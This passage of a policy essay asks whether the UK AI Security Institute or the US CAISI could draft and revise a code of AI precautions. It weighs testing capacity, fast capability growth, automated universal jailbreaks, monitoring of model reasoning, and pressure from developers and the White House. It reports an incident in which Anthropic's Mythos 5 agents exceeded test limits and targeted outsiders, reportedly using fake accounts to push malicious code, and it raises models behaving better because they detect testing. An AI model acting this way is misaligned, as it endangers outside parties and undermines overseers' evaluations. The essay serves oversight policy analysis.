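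Capacity matters even more if the law requires the institute to test models itself. OpenAI's framework would make developers submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but would let them go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If three developers submitted models in the same week and CAISI had enough staff to test only two, the third could be released untested. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

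A code of precautions need not depend so heavily on the institute, because developers could pay independent teams to run the tests. The institute would still have to test some models itself to check whether the code's methods worked. AISI probably has enough people to do this for a handful of important precautions, but CAISI would find it difficult on its present budget. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and in July they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They could divide the technical work on a code in the same way, even if each country issued its own version.

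### How often a code would need revision

In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on the newer, harder ones.

At that rate, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they become about 3 times as long in six months, 10 times as long in a year and 100 times as long in two years. If the trend continued, 27 hours would become about 270 hours by November 2027, or almost seven working weeks, and about 2,700 hours a year later, well over a working year. The trend could slow or speed up, but someone planning a code should not assume that models will stay roughly the same until the next edition.

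Drafting time also adds to the age of the evidence behind a code. If an institute takes *D* months to write each edition and publishes a new one every *R* months, the evidence behind the old edition is *R* + *D* months old by the time the new one appears. The drafting times in this table are invented.

| Revision schedule | Age of the evidence when the next edition appears | Growth in time horizons by then |
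|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, with 1 month of drafting | 4 months | About 2 times |
| Every 6 months, with 2 months of drafting | 8 months | Nearly 5 times |
| Every year, with 3 months of drafting | 15 months | About 18 times |
| Every 2 years, with 6 months of drafting | 30 months | Over 300 times |

The growth would stay below fourfold only if the institute kept *R* + *D* under 7.2 months. Revising the telecoms code took about 11 months, well over that limit, and OSHA's workplace standards would exceed it by far more.

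Rapid improvement in models would soon make some tests obsolete. An institute might choose cyber tasks that the best models fail and the next generation can barely complete. A year later, nearly every new model might complete them all, and the test would no longer help a developer decide which models needed stronger safeguards. METR similarly says that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful as models get very good.

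Testing could also become more expensive. AISI found that agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take people longer. If token use grew in proportion to task length, a tenfold rise in time horizons would raise the cost of those 20 evaluations from $2.7 million to $27 million. That is more than CAISI's whole annual budget under the House bill, which would stay at $20 million until 2032. Falling token prices would offset some of the increase, and evaluators can save money by stopping a test once the result is clear. But a flat budget looks inadequate for costs that may grow this quickly.

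Safeguards can go out of date just as suddenly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how many hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A rule requiring safeguards to withstand 40 hours of human attack would have needed review after two months.

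Open-weight models also limit how long an institute has to update the code. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a new closed model could help an amateur attack a hospital, an institute might have only a few months to recommend precautions before people could download a similar model. A yearly revision could easily come too late.

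### Why a longer time horizon is not a higher risk score

Time horizons measure what models can do on particular tasks, and most of METR's tasks involve software. A model could improve greatly at programming without becoming much better at helping someone make a biological weapon, so none of these growth figures means that AI becomes ten times as dangerous each year.

Risk also depends on what a model tends to do and what its developer lets it do. Two companies might have models with the same time horizon, but one gives its agents passwords to live hospital systems while the other keeps them in a closed test environment. The first company would need much stronger precautions, but a court could not tell that from the models' time horizons.

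The 50 percent success rate can mislead as well. A criminal who can try an attack a hundred times may need a model to succeed only once, while a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations needs it to work almost every time. A code could sensibly use time horizons to decide when to review a test, but should not use them to decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

### Lasting outcomes and short annexes

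The code could be divided into a main text and technical annexes. This would leave the level of protection to ministers, and it would also spare the institute from rewriting the whole code every few months. The main text might require developers to be able to detect and stop an agent before it harms anyone outside a test. A technical annex would then describe suitable network controls, how quickly monitors should respond, and how large a token budget to use. AISI might need to revise the annex every three months, but the main text could last for years.

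A code that combined a broad requirement with a detailed annex would have helped in July. An annex based on common practice would have allowed open internet access, so detailed instructions alone would not have covered what went wrong. AISI would still have failed to meet the broader requirement to stop its agents from targeting outsiders.

Broad outcomes give a developer less guidance on what to do before releasing a model. They can also be unfair, because almost any accident looks preventable afterwards. Courts could reduce that unfairness by treating compliance with the current annex as strong evidence in the developer's favour, though not as a complete defence.

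Khan points out that if the annexes were binding in the US, every change would need notice and comment, which would make frequent revision harder. Quarterly updates would therefore be much more realistic if the annexes served as evidence of good practice rather than as rules. Even then, five annexes would mean 20 revisions a year, a lot of work for an institute with only 15 specially paid experts.

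The institute could reduce the work by revising an annex only when something important had changed, for example if most new models had started to pass a test meant to distinguish between them, or if someone had found an attack that the annex did not cover. Each annex should still have an expiry date, so that a short-staffed institute could not leave an obsolete one in place indefinitely. When an annex expired, developers would have to rely on the main text and their own judgement until a new one appeared.

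The July incident gives some idea of how fast AISI can work when a problem is urgent. AISI took about two months to investigate, change its controls and resume most of its tests. METR's time horizons would have grown by about half in that time. Two months is quick enough for an annex, but AISI had paused its own riskiest tests while it worked, and it could not make developers pause theirs. A minister or regulator with emergency powers could tell developers to suspend a particular kind of test until the new annex was ready.

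## Whether partnership with developers and control by ministers compromise the institutes

AISI's relationships with developers and ministers could both distort any code it writes. AISI needs models to test before it can update a code, and the companies that supply those models would have to follow the code. Ministers decide who runs AISI, how much money it gets and, in practice, whether it survives.

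Partnership with developers risks capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Control by ministers is a different problem, because ministers are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, but not to present that decision as a technical finding or suppress findings that embarrass them.

### What AISI needs from developers

Suppose AISI's draft code requires experts to spend 40 hours attacking a model before its release, and a developer due to send AISI its next model in two weeks argues that 20 hours would be plenty. The officials drafting the code want the model to arrive on time and the developer's engineers to talk freely, so they have a reason to settle on 30 hours even if the developer makes no threats.

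Developers also benefit from the relationship, which limits the pressure. AISI finds weaknesses that they would rather fix before criminals find them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI may value the testing, or it may prefer CAISI to a stricter overseer.

Some of the terms of access are public. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not specify how long AISI may test a model before release or whether AISI may publish what it finds.

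The memorandum covers other things the government wants from Google. The two sides will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. Google DeepMind will try to build a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and will give British scientists priority access to its research tools. A minister who wanted all this might not welcome a code that annoyed the company, even if AISI were willing to write one.

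The memorandum's conflict-of-interest wording covers only government purchasing. Neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict over future contracts, and signing is not meant to help or harm Google's bids for them. The memorandum has no rule for the conflict that would arise if AISI wrote precautions for a company that also supplied its models and shared its research. The omission is understandable because writing such a code was not AISI's job in 2025, but AISI would need a rule before taking that job on.

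Google DeepMind and AISI plan extensive joint research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Google DeepMind promises to share its own models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint reports (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The research will cover three subjects: monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, studying how a model can harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and estimating AI's effects on the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names the monitoring and the economic research as the initial subjects.

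Monitoring a model's reasoning is an obvious candidate for a code of precautions. If AISI recommended it, Google DeepMind would have to follow a rule based on science it had helped to develop. Isaac and Larter also mention earlier work on the subject with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the largest developers at least share this advantage. A smaller company might find that the code was based on a method designed around its rivals' models.

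However, AISI could hardly judge the method without working on it, and the partnership has not made AISI promote it. A year after the announcement, AISI still warned that researchers did not understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

Recruitment creates a subtler problem, because few people can break a frontier model's safeguards and many of them have worked for a developer. Both institutes have senior staff who came from OpenAI, and the researcher chosen to lead CAISI in April 2026 came from Anthropic. Former developer staff may regard their old employer's habits as good practice, and those who hope to go back may avoid a public quarrel. But their experience also makes them harder to fool, because they know where a company is likely to have cut corners.

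At least one former official has criticised the companies in public. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, once AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. Irving had already left AISI, so the remark is better evidence of his own candour than of the institute's.

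### Whether AISI has softened a finding

The clearest proof of capture would be an internal finding and a milder published version of it. Neither Transformer's comparison of the two institutes nor the news coverage of the autumn's access dispute describes such a case. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see AISI's drafts. The Trends Report also doesn't name the systems it covers, so its readers wouldn't notice if AISI had left out an embarrassing result.

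The closest reported example is Byrne's complaint to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Readers can presumably see that a document has been redacted, but they would not know if the evaluator had left something out to avoid an argument.

There is also good evidence that partnership with developers does not compromise the institutes. On 4 August 2026 AISI published its report on the July incident and named the models responsible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. The publicity would have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares.

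AISI published a second report on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment. The two organisations disagreed about why newer Claude models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would be a more welcome explanation for Anthropic than the models recognising that they were being tested. An institute anxious to please Anthropic could have accepted its interpretation or kept the disagreement private.

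These reports show that AISI can publish findings a developer dislikes, but candour was unusually easy in this case. The agents had contacted outsiders, so the story might well have come out anyway, and AISI had its own reasons for explaining how much of the blame lay with the models. Choosing a strict threshold over a lenient one would attract less attention and might lose AISI more goodwill.

### The access episode of September and October 2026

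By September, developers no longer had sole control over access to their models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

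By July the administration was reportedly also approving the lists of organisations that could use the companies' most restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September and offered it only to US organisations. AISI did not get to test it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which came out the same week.

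Later news suggested that Anthropic's decision, which came exactly four weeks after AISI's critical report, was prompted by Washington rather than made in retaliation. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners.

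A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it but declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI's response to the request is less clear, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the three models the two companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

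On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. The next day Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

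The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention run from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the model's launch on 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days.

A third party had interrupted a voluntary arrangement that AISI and the developers both apparently wanted to continue. Even the most lenient code would not have been enough to get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Softening a code to please developers would therefore make the code worse and be a poor way to secure access.

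The episode also gives AISI a reason to avoid offending the White House. If a British code required developers to let AISI test every model before release, it would conflict with an American policy of testing first. Knowing that Washington could respond by asking for another hold, AISI's drafters might leave the requirement out without being asked.

If AISI loses early access, it can presumably still test a model once it is on general sale, as any customer could, but with the normal safeguards switched on and no help from the developer's engineers. That would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and went only to approved American users. Models too dangerous to sell to everyone are also among those a code most needs to cover.

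### CAISI's year under the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

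CAISI also became less open. By early May it had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the three new agreements without explanation, though the testing may have continued unchanged.

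Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban was apparently not total, since CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November ABC News still said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI had little say in the year's biggest decisions about releasing models. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before export restrictions took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the President, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The request to limit GPT-5.6 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology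 Policy, although testing such models is CAISI's job.

By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the heads of those two offices, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Cairncross's office had also asked developers to withhold models from Britain's AISI. He could thus influence both CAISI's work and AISI's access to models.

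ABC News reports critics' fears that the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the industry, but gives no example of an altered finding. Blocking publication alone would be a serious problem if CAISI wrote the code. Suppose CAISI recommended 20 hours of testing and a hospital's lawyers suspected that CAISI's own experiments had supported 40. If the results stayed secret, neither the lawyers nor the court could find out whether the recommendation was based on the experiments or on pressure from the White House.

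Some people told ABC News that the new arrangement, by having CAISI work closer to the President, could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, given how little weight its findings carried in June. That prominence would help CAISI get a code issued, but would make it harder to convince a judge that technical evidence had determined the code's contents.

### AISI's place in Whitehall

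AISI is also close to its head of government, and so far this seems to have helped it. Transformer reports that Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Transformer also judges that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI. Burnham quoted AISI's November warning to MPs, which supports that judgement.

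That influence depends on the Prime Minister wanting the advice. Someone who helps shape the government's AI policy and also helps lead AISI would be in an awkward position if AISI's tests showed the policy was failing. Another prime minister might want to keep such a warning private.

The Mythos 5.1 dispute showed in a small way how the institute and its department differ. When journalists asked about AISI's lack of access to the model, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, which was probably true but did not answer the question. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

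Transformer describes nothing at AISI comparable to what happened at CAISI, but a British government could do much of the same without asking Parliament. No Act requires AISI to publish anything or guarantees its budget. Civil service employment rules would probably make it harder to dismiss an official within four days, but a minister could still delay a report or take down a web page.

### Six ways to protect the author

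The table shows a rough verdict on each of six remedies for AISI. The last two columns would be the same for CAISI, since the White House and the Commerce Department fill the role of ministers there.

| Remedy | Pressure from developers | Pressure from British ministers | White House control of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | Greatly reduces it | Leaves it, and may increase it | Barely affects it |
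| Statutory footing | Leaves it | Reduces it | Leaves it |
| Fixed-term appointments | Leaves it | Reduces it | Leaves it |
| A duty to publish | Reduces it | Reduces it | Makes a hold public sooner |
| Limits on moves to and from developers | Reduces it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Open consultation | Exposes lobbying over the code | Exposes changes to the draft | Leaves it |

With a legal right to test models, AISI could insist on 40 hours of testing and still receive the next model. But the amendment to the cyber security bill, as Smith reads it, would give the inspection powers to the government, so AISI might escape its dependence on developers by becoming more dependent on ministers. A minister seeking investment from a company could decide not to inspect it.

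A legal power to compel access would probably not have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one to British customers, so it would have lost no sales by refusing. If the US government reimposed export restrictions like those of June, a developer that obeyed a British order might break American law.

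An Act establishing AISI could set out its purpose and make ministers ask Parliament before abolishing it or changing its job. Transformer argues that a similar law would "help insulate" CAISI from political influence. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency there. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's task of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A different parent body might suit CAISI better, but all of these departments answer to the same President.

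A statutory basis alone gives an institute little protection. NIST has had one for over a century, and the administration could still stop one of its centres from publishing. An Act for AISI would have to protect specific things, such as its control over its own findings. It would also leave AISI's relationship with developers unchanged unless Parliament added a power to obtain models. Ministers did not propose such a power when they promised a statutory footing in 2025.

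Fixed terms would make it harder to remove a director for an unwelcome finding. Britain already gives the head of the National Audit Office a single ten-year term, and the government cannot remove them without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Ten years seems long for a field that changes this fast, but a single five-year term would also free AISI's director from worrying about reappointment. A government could still underfund the institute or ignore it.

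A law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal might not survive in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Unlike that bureau, CAISI does not make or enforce rules, so a court might treat its director differently. Even if a court upheld such a law, it would not have stopped Fall from resigning.

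A duty to publish would do more than the other remedies because it works against pressure from both developers and ministers. It might require AISI to publish the main results of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's release. A developer could no longer hope to persuade AISI to withhold the results, and a minister could not delay them until after an election. Publication would also give courts the evidence behind the code.

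The duty would need an exception for details that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak. AISI should decide what to leave out, and say how much it left out and why. If ministers made those decisions, they could use the exception to suppress whatever they liked. Developers might share less if they knew the results would be published, as the Tony Blair Institute would predict, but a right to compel access would limit how much they could withhold.

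AISI should also have to list the models it asked to test but did not receive. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times about a week after its launch, and about the White House's request from Politico more than two weeks after that. A list would not have overcome the request, but it would have let Parliament start asking questions on the first day.

Limits on moves between AISI and developers would address the revolving door directly, but a broad ban would be a mistake. AISI already pays less than the companies. If it also barred staff from working for a developer for two years after leaving, many of the people who are best at breaking safeguards would not apply. British civil servants already need permission for some jobs after leaving government, and American officials generally may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest.

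A narrower rule could build on those by requiring everyone who tested models or drafted the code to declare any shares in a developer, and by keeping new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year. Only the few people who chose the code's thresholds would have to wait a long time before joining a company bound by it. The rule would not reduce ministerial pressure, although it might have helped Burns a little. If CAISI had published rules on this and Burns had met them, the White House would have found it harder to cite a past job at Anthropic as a reason for dismissal.

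Open consultation on the code would expose a different kind of influence. AISI would publish its draft, every comment it received and a record of its meetings with developers and ministers. If the required testing then fell from 40 hours to 20, readers could see who asked for the change and what reasons they gave. NIST adopted a similar practice after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair.

Even if AISI were open about the comments it received, a developer could still withhold a model a month later, and a minister could still decline to issue a draft, however well AISI had consulted on it. The companies would also still submit the longest and best-informed responses. AISI could offset that by paying independent testers to check the companies' technical claims, perhaps with some of its extra £120 million.

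None of the six would do much about the White House's control of access, which is largely a matter for diplomacy. Britain could ask for advance notice of any future hold and for an agreed limit on how long American testing may take before AISI can start its own. CAISI could also share its results with AISI during a hold, under their existing agreement, but that would depend on the White House, which now has a large say in what CAISI does.
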